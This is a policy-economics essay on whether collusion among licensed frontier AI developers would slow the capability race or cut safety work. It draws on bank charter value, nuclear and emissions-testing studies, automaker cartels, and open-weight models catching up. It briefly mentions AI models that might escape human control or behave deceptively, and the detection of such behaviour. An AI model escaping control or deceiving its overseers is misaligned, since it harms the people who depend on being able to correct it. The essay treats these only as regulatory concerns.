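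Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about sharing. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also move everyone closer to danger, and the developer would bear the full hazard it created. In his model, developers slow to the pace a cartel would choose, even though each still decides for itself how much research to do.

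The two models give different results because research is harmless in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If research is dangerous, each developer's work harms its rivals in an additional way, and more than half of it must leak before a joint decision increases developers' research. Licensees who take the risk of catastrophe seriously would probably agree to do less capability research. Those who think the risk is remote might agree to do more, so safety advocates should insist on an explicit limit. Gan's result also requires complete and immediate publication. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and outsiders would read whatever they published.

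### Which agreements would slow the race?

An explicit limit on the pace of research is the most reliable, because it applies however much the developers would gain from going faster. Profit pools and fixed market shares can also slow the race by making it less valuable to get ahead, but both are vulnerable to renegotiation. Steen and Sørgard describe a model by Martin Osborne and Carolyn Pitchik in which each cartel member's quota depends on how much damage it could do by leaving, so members build spare capacity to make their threat to leave credible. A developer with a much better AI model could likewise demand a larger share when the agreement came up for renewal. If developers expected this, they would keep racing to improve their bargaining positions. Fixed shares would slow research only if the licensing authority could hold the developers to them.

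An agreement on price alone seems more likely to speed up the race than to slow it. The theory is mixed, but Kang's results support this view, and frontier AI resembles the industries where he found the largest effects. The prediction would be weaker if one developer were already securely ahead commercially, or if each expected a breakthrough to end the agreement soon.

Unfortunately, price is also easier to agree on. In *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, Fershtman and Muller (1986) considered firms that compete on long-term investment but collude on prices or market shares. Steen and Sørgard explain that rivals can see a price cut and respond quickly, whereas research is harder to observe. Competition law, however, favours agreements on research, because most countries ban price-fixing but allow some research cooperation. If governments lifted the ban for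 licensed developers without inspecting their research, an agreement on price might well last longer than one on the pace of research.

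## Would protected profits be spent on safety?

An agreement on price may speed up the race, but the extra profit could still make each developer safer at any given speed. People who expect this tend to conflate the claim that richer companies can afford more safety work with the claim that companies with large future profits take fewer risks because they have more to lose. A $1 billion gift would help a developer pay for safety work but give it no new reason to fear losing its licence. Expecting high profits in ten years would give it that reason, but wouldn't pay for any tests today.

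### Something to lose

Economists who study banks call the second idea charter value, after the charter that licenses a bank. It is the present value of the future rents that a firm loses if it fails or loses its licence. Suppose a licensed developer will earn a rent of 10 a year, starting next year, and a dollar due in a year is worth 90 cents today. Its licence is then worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90

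Suppose also that the developer could gain 6 by skipping some tests, which would add 5 percentage points to its chance of losing the licence. The expected loss is 4.5, so it skips them. If limited competition doubled its rent to 20, the licence would be worth 180 and the expected loss would be 9, so the developer would run the tests. It would do so at any rent above about 13.3.

Protected profits encourage safety testing only if the developer expects them to last. If it values next year's dollar at 70 cents because it thinks a new technology will soon end its rents, a rent of 20 a year is worth only about 47 in total. The added risk from skipping the tests then costs it 2.3, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them.

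Higher profits can also make cutting corners more attractive. If skipping the tests brings a release forward, doubling the profit from each month of sales raises the gain from skipping them from 6 to 12, which is more than 9. This is why doubling the whole industry's profits changes nothing in Gan's race model.

Reckless rivals also weaken a developer's motive to be careful. Suppose they have already created a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer. The careful developer with a rent of 20 now has only a 60% chance of keeping its charter value of 180, so its expected loss from adding a 5% risk of its own falls from 9 to 5.4. That is less than the 6 it would gain, so it takes the risk. Charter value therefore improves safety most when rivals are already fairly careful.

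The developer counts only its own loss, however large the rent. If an accident would cost other people 10,000, skipping the tests causes them an expected loss of 500, but the developer still weighs only its own expected loss of 9. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives an idea of how wide this gap could be. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for some 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $10 billion in expectation from the same risk. If collusion doubled the company's value, its expected loss would be $20 billion, or about 0.06% of the American loss. Its managers presumably also want to stay alive, but higher profits wouldn't strengthen that motive.

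The loss must also fall on the firm that behaves badly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the size of a shared catastrophe does not, because a catastrophe harms careful and careless firms alike. But nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster, so liability may not deter a company that foresees this. An authority that can revoke a licence for dangerous conduct before any harm occurs avoids this problem.

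### Evidence from banking

Banks are the natural test of the idea, because they need a licence and other people bear much of the loss when they fail. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between safe loans and a gamble that earns less on average. If the gamble succeeds, the bank keeps the winnings. If it fails, the bank loses its licence and the deposit insurer repays the depositors.

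Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits and no money of its own. Safe loans return 8%. The gamble returns 12% four times in five and otherwise loses 20%, for an average of 5.6%. If depositors receive 6%, the bank earns 2 a year from safe loans and an average of 4.8 from the gamble, or 2.8 more. But at the earlier discount factor of 0.9, the bank's future profits from safe loans are worth 18, and a one-in-five chance of losing them costs 3.6, so the bank makes the safe loans. If competition for deposits pushes the interest rate up to 7%, the gamble earns 3 more than the safe loans. The future profits are then worth only 9 and the risk to them costs 1.8, so the bank gambles.

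In this model, a government can make banks cautious again by capping the interest they pay depositors, which amounts to a price agreement enforced by the state. Banks would have trouble keeping such an agreement on their own because, as Hellmann and colleagues explain, a bank that offered slightly more interest than its rivals could attract extra deposits and gamble with them. Governments can instead require bank owners to put more of their own money at risk. This also works, but holding that money is expensive and reduces the future profits that make banks careful, so owners have to put up an inefficiently large amount.

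The best-known evidence comes from Keeley (1990), *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. Keeley asked why American deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for most of its fifty years. He hypothesized that growing competition had lowered banks' charter values, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. His sample, according to the 1988 working paper of the same name, was 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He used the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value as a sign of market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were safer.

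A high market value may also reflect good management, which would make a bank both profitable and safe even where competition is strong. Hellmann and colleagues point out that financial reforms in East Asia let banks into new and riskier business while also cutting into profits. Governments did little to strengthen supervision, and in some countries supervisors left for better-paid private jobs. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from competition.

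*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviews the empirical studies of whether competition makes banks riskier and calls the evidence "mixed". It also shows that, in theory, less competition can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans. Borrowers who owe more keep less of a modest success, so they have more reason to take risks, and the bank ends up with worse loans. Similarly, a hospital that pays twice as much for an AI model might save money by employing fewer people to check its answers.

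Later tests have not settled the matter, even within Spain. Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, measured Spanish banks' risk by the share of commercial loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. They found no link between risk and the usual measures of market concentration, but banks that could charge borrowers a larger margin over cost had fewer bad loans, as charter value would predict. Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2020), in *How does bank competition affect credit risk?*, used records of individual Spanish business loans from 1992 to 2007 and found the opposite, that credit risk fell as competition increased. The studies define competition and risk differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Bad loans are also an incomplete measure of the risk of bank failure, because a bank with high margins can absorb more losses.

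Charter value seems to influence banks, but other influences can outweigh it. Its effect may be even weaker in AI, because a bank whose gamble fails soon becomes insolvent and loses its licence, whereas a developer could sell a dangerous model at a profit for years before anything went wrong.

### Airlines, reactors and emissions tests

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) is the classic study of money and safety outside banking. She followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This fits both claims, since an airline short of money may put off maintenance, and one that expects to go bankrupt has less to lose from a crash.

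But profits can come from efficiency or strong demand as well as from weak competition. Airlines faced much more competition after Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, yet American flying continued to get safer, with the government's safety rules and inspectors still in place. Rose's results are a reason to watch a developer that is running out of money, but they do not show that customers should pay cartel prices to keep every developer highly profitable.

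Nuclear power gives a more direct test of competition. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the rest, to remove nationwide trends. It reported fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure among workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The plants also produced considerably more electricity.

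Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant became more expensive for its owner. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so every hour of operation earned a lot. At a margin of $30 per megawatt-hour, for example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose $720,000 each day it was shut. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so an outage may have mattered less to its managers. A protected AI developer could become similarly relaxed about safety if governments guaranteed its income whatever it did.

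Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and was statistically insignificant when they used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. If Lei and Tsai are right, competition did not make reactors detectably safer, but their results are no evidence that it made them more dangerous. Neither study can measure the chance of a meltdown directly. Hausman stresses that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one, and that her explanation depends on a regulator being able to shut an unsafe plant. She warns that the result may not hold for a plant near closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

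Vehicle inspection is the clearest case of competition making things worse. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State. Sites with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. The state restricted the price of a test, so a lenient result was one of the few things a site could offer to win business, even though other people had to breathe the exhaust.

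The three industries differ in how carelessness affects a firm's revenue. A nuclear operator loses revenue when its plant shuts down, and an airline loses passengers if it seems dangerous, but an inspection site loses customers by being careful. AI developers face both kinds of pressure. Customers may leave a developer whose model is unreliable, but they may also leave one whose model refuses a risky request that a rival's model would carry out. Most customers cannot see whether a developer has skimped on work to prevent a catastrophe, so competition gives developers no incentive to do that work.

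Inspection sites are even more like AI auditors than like AI developers. If licensees could choose and pay their own auditors, auditors would compete for clients, and a strict one might lose them. A licensing authority could prevent this by assigning and paying the auditors itself. Fixing the price of an audit would not be enough, since inspection sites in New York could still compete by being lenient when their prices were restricted.

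### What developers might do with more money

Cash is probably not the main limit on frontier developers' safety work. In Gan's scenario, a developer could double its safety work without earning more by giving up a tenth of its capability research, but it doesn't because it would lose time to its rivals.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms racing exceeds a critical number, above which they race at a loss. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in a less crowded race, more resources may improve safety because firms can afford both safety work and development. Much as with charter value, the likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI has something worth protecting, and spends part of the extra money on protecting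 it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Nobody knows whether two or three developers is few enough. In the earlier example, safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and each firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, so AGI is worth building for the winner only if the probability of catastrophe is below one third. Developers who disagree about that probability will also disagree about whether there are more or fewer of them than the critical number. The same subsidy could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on a probability that people estimate very differently.

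Even guaranteed spending on safety research has a smaller effect than one might expect. In Gan's model, all three racing developers must put a larger share of their computing power into safety and can then choose their research again.

| Computing power each developer must spend on safety | Computing power spent on capability research in the race | Probability of catastrophe in the race | Probability under a common rule on pace |
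|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75%, the maximum | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety computing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if the developers had kept capability research at 50%, so racing faster cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. They speed up because safety work has already removed some of the danger, so another month of delay would remove less. The remaining improvement is still large, about the same as that from removing one of the three developers. But a common rule on pace lowers the probability far more, even with safety left at 5%.

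The bottom row leaves no computing power for customers, which no real company could accept for long. Real developers would therefore speed up less, and the result would be somewhat better than 54%. The result would be worse if the required work were badly chosen, and a company could meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary product testing. In Gan's model, safety learning has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast.

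No good data show whether developers have spent more on safety as their revenue has grown. Leading developers do not publish comparable safety budgets, and the same work may make a model both safer and more useful. One case suggests caution in assuming that extra profits would go to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly at the time, but so was demand for its computing power.

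### Could safety money come without a cartel?

Managers with protected profits may prefer an easier life to difficult safety work, and shareholders may want the money. Suppose a price agreement earned the licensees an extra $30 billion a year, and they put 5% of it into safety, the same share as Gan assumes for computing power. Customers would pay an extra $30 billion for $1.5 billion of safety work. Three annual licence fees of $500 million would raise the same $1.5 billion, and the authority could spend it on inspectors and independent research instead of relying on the licensees to fund safety voluntarily.

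Licensees could pay licence fees without colluding, just as competing firms already pay taxes and fees and pass some of the cost on to customers. A flat fee favours large companies, so the authority might instead base the fee on the computing power used for capability research, which would also make racing more expensive. The authority would have to check that developers did not cut their own safety budgets in response.

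A fee also reduces what a licensee has to lose. The developer in the earlier example, with a rent of 20, ran its tests because its licence was worth 180. If the authority took 8 a year, the remaining 12 would make the licence worth 108. A 5% added risk of losing it would then cost 5.4, less than the 6 gained by skipping tests, so the developer would go back to skipping them. To keep the developer testing, the authority could take at most about 6.7 a year. Advocates of collusion therefore cannot count the same dollar both as money for safety research and as future profit that makes the developer careful.

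A forfeitable bond could give developers a reason to run the tests without a cartel. The developer with a rent of only 10 needed another 30 at stake before it would run them. The authority could require it to deposit money that it would lose along with its licence. Like bank capital, the deposit has a cost. If tying up the money cost the developer 3% a year more than the deposit earned, the bond would have to be about 41 instead of 30, because the developer's future profits would shrink. If this net cost were above about 11% a year, a larger bond would make the developer less careful. But at ordinary borrowing costs, a bond looks much cheaper for customers than doubling the developer's rent. An authority could also increase the chance of catching skipped tests, which would make the existing rent a stronger reason to run them.

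*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A developer might sign because it would pay nothing unless its profits became that large. Such a commitment is a flawed source of safety funding because most of the money would arrive after the most dangerous period.

The commitment could help sooner by making winning less valuable. If Gan's three developers each promised to give away half the contest prize, and the losers received none of that half, the prize's share of the industry's value to them would fall from one half to one third. The racing hurdle would drop from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to between 53% and 75%. A developer that promised alone would have less reason to race, but its rivals would still stand to win the whole prize.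 A tax on windfall profits would apply to all of them, and governments could pass one without permitting any agreement among the developers.

Governments could also pay for safety directly. UChicago News reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a publicly funded AI project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private developers to be more careful. The project would have to keep putting safety first even when it was losing the race. If the government came to see it as a matter of national prestige, the project could become another competitor.

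## Would colluding developers agree to do less for safety?

Safety work sometimes wins customers, so competing developers may do more of it than they would like. They can save money by agreeing to do less. A developer that breaks such an agreement makes its product safer, whereas one that defects in the race Askell and colleagues described makes its product more dangerous.

Suppose three developers each earn 30 a year doing only the safety work their licences require. Extra work costs a developer 10 and attracts customers worth 8 from each rival that does not do it. The first developer to do the extra work gains 16, pays 10 and ends up with 36, while the other two fall to 22. Each of those two then earns more by doing the extra work too. Once all three do it, none has gained customers and each earns 20.

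All three would rather go back to earning 30, so they have a reason to agree that none will exceed the minimum. The agreement saves them 30 in total. If each developer's extra work would have spared the public 100 in harm, the agreement exposes the public to 300 more in harm.

According to the French technology site Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that AI developers could face charges of manipulating quality if they agreed with one another not to deploy safety measures. Competitors manipulate quality when they agree not to improve their products.

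### When customers reward safety

An agreement to do less for safety does harm only if developers would otherwise have done more. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks competition gives them good reason to do more. According to Clubic, he argues that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so a developer that does not correct its models' behaviour will fall behind.

Whether a developer profits from doing the extra work depends partly on whether customers can tell it has been done. If only a share *v* of the customers who care about the work can tell, the first developer to do it gains 16*v*, so *v* must be above 62.5% for that developer to recover its cost of 10.

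Customers notice a failure when it is fairly common and hurts them. A business soon finds out if an AI agent deletes its files, but it cannot learn from experience whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Most victims of such a weapon would also be other people. Zuckerberg's argument holds for the first kind of failure but is weak for the second.

Published tests can make safety easier for buyers to judge. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, released its first star ratings in February 1997. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars under its criteria, but a Volvo did so that July. However, crash tests mostly concern the people inside the car. Fewer buyers will pay extra for cleaner exhaust, because other people breathe most of the fumes.

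An agreement to withhold information can therefore do as much damage as an agreement to withhold safety work. Suppose the extra safety work would bring the first developer 12.8 if 80% of customers could judge it. If the three developers agreed not to publish safety results and that share fell to 40%, the work would bring in only 6.4, and none of them would do it. To check that the others were keeping to the agreement, each developer would only have to watch their public announcements.

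Carmakers that sold in Europe made an agreement of this kind about recycling. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 of them and their trade association about €458 million for a cartel that lasted from 2002 to 2017. They had agreed not to advertise how much of an old car could be recycled, or how much recycled material a new one contained. The Commission concluded that they wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which would reduce the pressure to do more than the law required. The companies also agreed not to pay the firms that dismantled old cars. Mercedes-Benz reported the cartel and escaped a fine. Nobody knows how many buyers would have cared about recycling, so it is hard to say how much recycling the agreement prevented.

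### Detroit and smog

In the best-known American case, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing air pollution controls, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted that the federal government itself had encouraged the companies to work together on such controls. The department alleged that they had used this cooperation since 1953 to hold the work back.

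In 1955 the companies had signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls. Judge Manuel Real, who heard later lawsuits by states and cities, explained in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that no company could release information about a control device, or announce that it would use one, unless the others agreed.

Fifteen states gave specific examples in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). One concerned positive crankcase ventilation, which returns gases that leak inside an engine to be burned. The states alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit the device to cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier and at least some had been willing to. The states also alleged that in late 1962 and 1963 the companies agreed to delay an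 improved version.

No trial tested these allegations, so no court established whether the companies had held back pollution controls, or for how long. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. In the later lawsuits, Real recorded, the states and cities alleged longer delays, of at least three model years for crankcase ventilation nationwide and at least seven for closed crankcase controls. But they did not try to prove any specific delay. Real dismissed their request that the companies fit pollution controls to cars already on the road, because he considered smog a public nuisance and thought antitrust law existed only to protect competition.

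The companies kept competing to sell cars, and the plaintiffs did not claim otherwise. The alleged arrangement was a form of semi-collusion, in which firms collude on some things while competing on others. AI developers would do much the same if they raced to improve capabilities but agreed to limit safety work. The public would then get neither the slower pace that advocates of collusion want nor the safety improvements that competition might have produced.

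The settlement seems to have changed the companies' behaviour. Real reported that by 1973 even the plaintiffs conceded the companies were "now competing like crazy". But Congress had passed a much stricter clean air law in 1970, so the settlement may not have been the main cause of the change.

### Small tanks and late trucks

The clearest proof of collusion on a safety-like feature comes from German carmakers, who admitted it. Many diesel cars inject AdBlue, a urea solution, into their exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Up to a point, more AdBlue removes more of them. According to the European Commission's summary of its decision (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km.

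If a hypothetical 16-litre tank has to last 10,000 km, a car can use 1.6 litres per 1,000 km. A company that wanted to inject 50% more would need a 24-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill after about 6,700 km. By agreeing on tank size and range, and exchanging estimates of average consumption, each company could therefore be fairly sure that the others did not plan to clean exhaust much better than the law required. DieselNet quotes the European Commission's finding that this removed uncertainty about such "over-fulfilment".

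The conduct lasted until October 2014, and the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €727 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies had the technology to do better than the legal standard, as DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported. The carmakers argued that they wanted to make refilling convenient for customers, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*.

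The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter about the case, describes the conduct as "by its very nature capable of restricting competition" on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Nobody therefore had to estimate how much extra pollution resulted. The case establishes that the companies coordinated, but it gives no such estimate. The authorities also investigated filters for petrol cars but dropped that part for lack of evidence, as Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains.

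Truck makers had earlier agreed both to delay cleaner technology and to coordinate prices. In July 2016 the European Commission fined Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF €2.93 billion for a cartel that ran from 1997 to 2011. MAN, the fifth member, reported the cartel and paid no fine. The five had coordinated list prices, when to introduce the technology for new emission standards, and how to pass its cost on to customers. In 1998 they agreed not to offer trucks that met the Euro 3 standard before the law required them to. This delayed adoption by any company that might have moved early, but they did not agree to miss the legal deadline.

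An agreement among AI developers on release dates could have a similar effect if new safety features usually arrive with new models. To avoid this, licensees that wanted to slow capability development would need to let one another add safeguards to existing models at any time.

### What a regulator can find out

Companies that agree not to exceed a minimum standard may also keep the standard low. Regulators usually base the standard on what they think companies can achieve, and the best evidence is often that one company is already achieving it. If no company exceeds this year's minimum, regulators won't have that evidence when they decide whether to raise it next year.

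Agreements about what to tell the regulator make this worse. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a stricter test is feasible. Each of three companies has a 30% chance of admitting that it is, perhaps because a stricter rule would hurt its rivals more. If the companies decide independently, the regulator has a 66% chance of hearing the truth from at least one. If each has promised to say nothing without the others' consent, all three must be willing, and the chance falls below 3%.

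Time reported an allegation of this kind against American carmakers, that their executives had falsely called some pollution controls technologically impossible. Competition from outside the industry broke the deadlock in California. In the mid-1960s the state approved exhaust controls made by companies that did not make cars, and General Motors, Ford and Chrysler then announced that they could fit controls to their 1966 models after all.

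An AI licensing authority would depend on its licensees more than California depended on the carmakers. An inventor could buy a car and test a device on it, but only the licensees would have the newest models and the computing power to experiment on them. They would also employ many of the people who know how to run those experiments. If they all said that a method for detecting deceptive behaviour did not work on their largest models, the authority might have nobody else to ask. A closed market would also keep out new developers who could show that the method worked.

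Without lying, the licensees could agree not to run an experiment that might show a stricter test to be practical, or agree to publish safety results only when all of them approved. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can clear it. Colluding licensees could also use that influence to set the threshold at a level that even the least careful of them already meets.

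The American settlement was meant to prevent such a united front. Its later version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), barred the companies from agreeing to withhold individual statements from regulators, but allowed them to submit joint ones. It also required them to license older patents on pollution controls free of charge and give technical reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. European officials later took a similar view of joint statements in their letter on the exhaust case. They did not object to carmakers preparing a common position on future laws, as long as the carmakers did not use it to coordinate what they sold.

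An AI authority could likewise require each licensee to answer technical questions separately and hand over the underlying results. It would still need its own researchers, with access to the models and enough computing power to repeat important experiments, because comparing the licensees' answers with one another would not show whether they were true.

### When colluding developers would do more

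The car cases are an imperfect guide to AI because carmakers lost almost nothing from the pollution their rivals caused. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could ruin all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful.

The developers may then agree to work that none would do alone, as with the shared test for dangerous behaviour. Suppose customers cannot see the extra work, and each developer's share still costs it 10 but reduces the expected loss of each of the three by *e*. A developer deciding alone would do the work only if *e* is above 10, but the three would agree to do it whenever *e* is above about 3.3.

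The carmakers agreed to do less about exhaust fumes, for which *e* is close to zero. Developers might agree to do more to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the industry, because *e* could then be large. But a developer that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will also put *e* near zero. The same licensees might sensibly agree to strict tests for models that could escape human control, and also agree not to spend extra on privacy or on protecting children. If both agreements were called safety standards, outsiders might struggle to tell them apart.

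A common standard can also weaken each developer's sense of responsibility. A developer might think its model needs three more months of testing but release it because the model has passed the tests the group agreed on. If something went wrong, the developer could say it had done as much as anyone else. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Nick Rowley, the lead attorney for subscribers suing four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, who objects to safety being "controlled by private self-serving agreements". His objection applies mainly to rules that the developers write and enforce themselves.

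### A minimum that anyone may exceed

Advocates of cooperation can reply that a licence would set a binding minimum, outsiders would check that licensees met it, and each licensee could do more. European competition officials accept that companies can cooperate in this way. The letter on the exhaust case, which gives their views rather than a formal decision, lists eight kinds of cooperation they saw no reason to investigate further. In one, the carmakers had jointly written specifications for parts of their exhaust systems. The officials did not pursue this, partly because the specifications set minimum quality requirements and each company remained free to demand more.

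A binding minimum safety standard limits the damage that collusion can do. If the licence in the first example had required the extra work, each developer would have earned 20 and the public would have avoided the 300 in harm, whether or not the developers colluded. Competition adds little protection against dangers that customers cannot see, so the minimum may provide nearly all of it.

But the German carmakers were already subject to a legal minimum when they colluded, and that minimum may have made it easier for them to agree. Companies that want to limit quality have to agree on a level, and a legal standard gives them an obvious one. As technology improves, the gap between what the standard requires and what companies could do also tends to grow until the regulator revises the standard.

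A minimum standard is also only as effective as the test used to enforce it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. This scandal was separate from the agreement on tanks, and it shows that a company can fall below a standard without help from its rivals.

Outside evaluators would make both kinds of evasion harder. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the first step of Amodei's September 2026 proposal, which would place independent evaluators inside frontier developers with access similar to an employee's. They could see whether a company could have exceeded the standard but chose not to. They might not discover whether it had agreed this with its rivals or decided alone to save money.

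The European cases suggest how a licensing authority could learn of an agreement to limit safety work. In each of the three cases, a member reported the cartel and escaped a fine, although the truck cartel had by then lasted 14 years and the recycling cartel 15. The authority could promise that the first licensee to report such an agreement would keep its licence, while the others risked losing theirs. As with cheating on pace, the threat of a penalty milder than closure would be more credible.

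Evaluators who work with several licensees could also make collusion easier by accident, because an agreement not to exceed the minimum is much easier to keep if each company knows what the others plan to do. European officials accepted that carmakers could discuss where to supply AdBlue only if they shared data on expected demand in anonymous, combined form. Evaluators could share companies' plans for future safety work only in that form too, but they would have to share the details of a dangerous flaw, because other developers might have the same one.

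## Would high prices and a closed market draw in outsiders?

Levenstein and Suslow found that new entry is one of the most common reasons cartels end. A cartel encourages entry by charging prices that a weaker product can undercut at a profit. An agreement to slow development encourages it further by giving weaker developers time to catch up.

Suppose a customer would pay up to 100 for a licensee's model and up to 70 for an outsider's, which costs the outsider 15 to run. If the licensees charge 40, the customer gains 60 by buying from them. To match that, the outsider would have to charge 10, less than its running cost, so it stays out. If the licensees agree to charge 80, the customer gains only 20 from their model. The outsider can then charge up to 50, for a margin of up to 35.

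The licensees could keep the outsider out by charging no more than 45, which is the outsider's running cost plus the difference in quality. But if they also slow down, and the outsider improves its model until customers value it at 90, that limit falls to 25, which makes an agreement on price harder to sustain.

Some customers are already switching to cheaper models, even without a cartel. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of one software company as saying that use of open-weight models had surged because the leading models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

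The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference when it tested models on cyberattack tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices.

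### How far behind are the outsiders?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months.

In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested only the models' skills at attacking computer systems.

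Newer figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that an outsider's ability to compete with the leading developers depends heavily on the skill being tested. The newsletter Interconnects reported that only two models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, beat it on a widely used general index, and that it was cheaper than both. But The Decoder reported that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

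An outsider can take customers without matching the leaders at everything. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. A price agreement might therefore fail well before outsiders can build the most dangerous systems.

### How long would the lead last?

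Suppose outsiders are *L* months behind and keep developing as fast as the licensees used to. If the licensees slow to a fraction *s* of that speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, and the outsiders draw level after

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. A four-month lead lasts eight months at half speed and 16 months at three-quarters speed. The table also includes the two pace limits from Gan's model of the race, converted to average speeds.

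| Licensees' speed, compared with before | Time until outsiders draw level if they start 4 months behind | If they start 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 4 months | 7 months |
| 26% (Gan's common rule) | 5 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 60% (Gan's rule allowing 12 months' delay) | 10 months | 17.5 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 28 months |

The common rule would take 69 months to complete, but outsiders would draw level within the first year.

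The calculation assumes that outsiders don't slow down when the leaders do. The published gaps can't confirm this, because they measure how long ago the leaders were where a follower is now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that doesn't tell us how long the follower will take to catch up.

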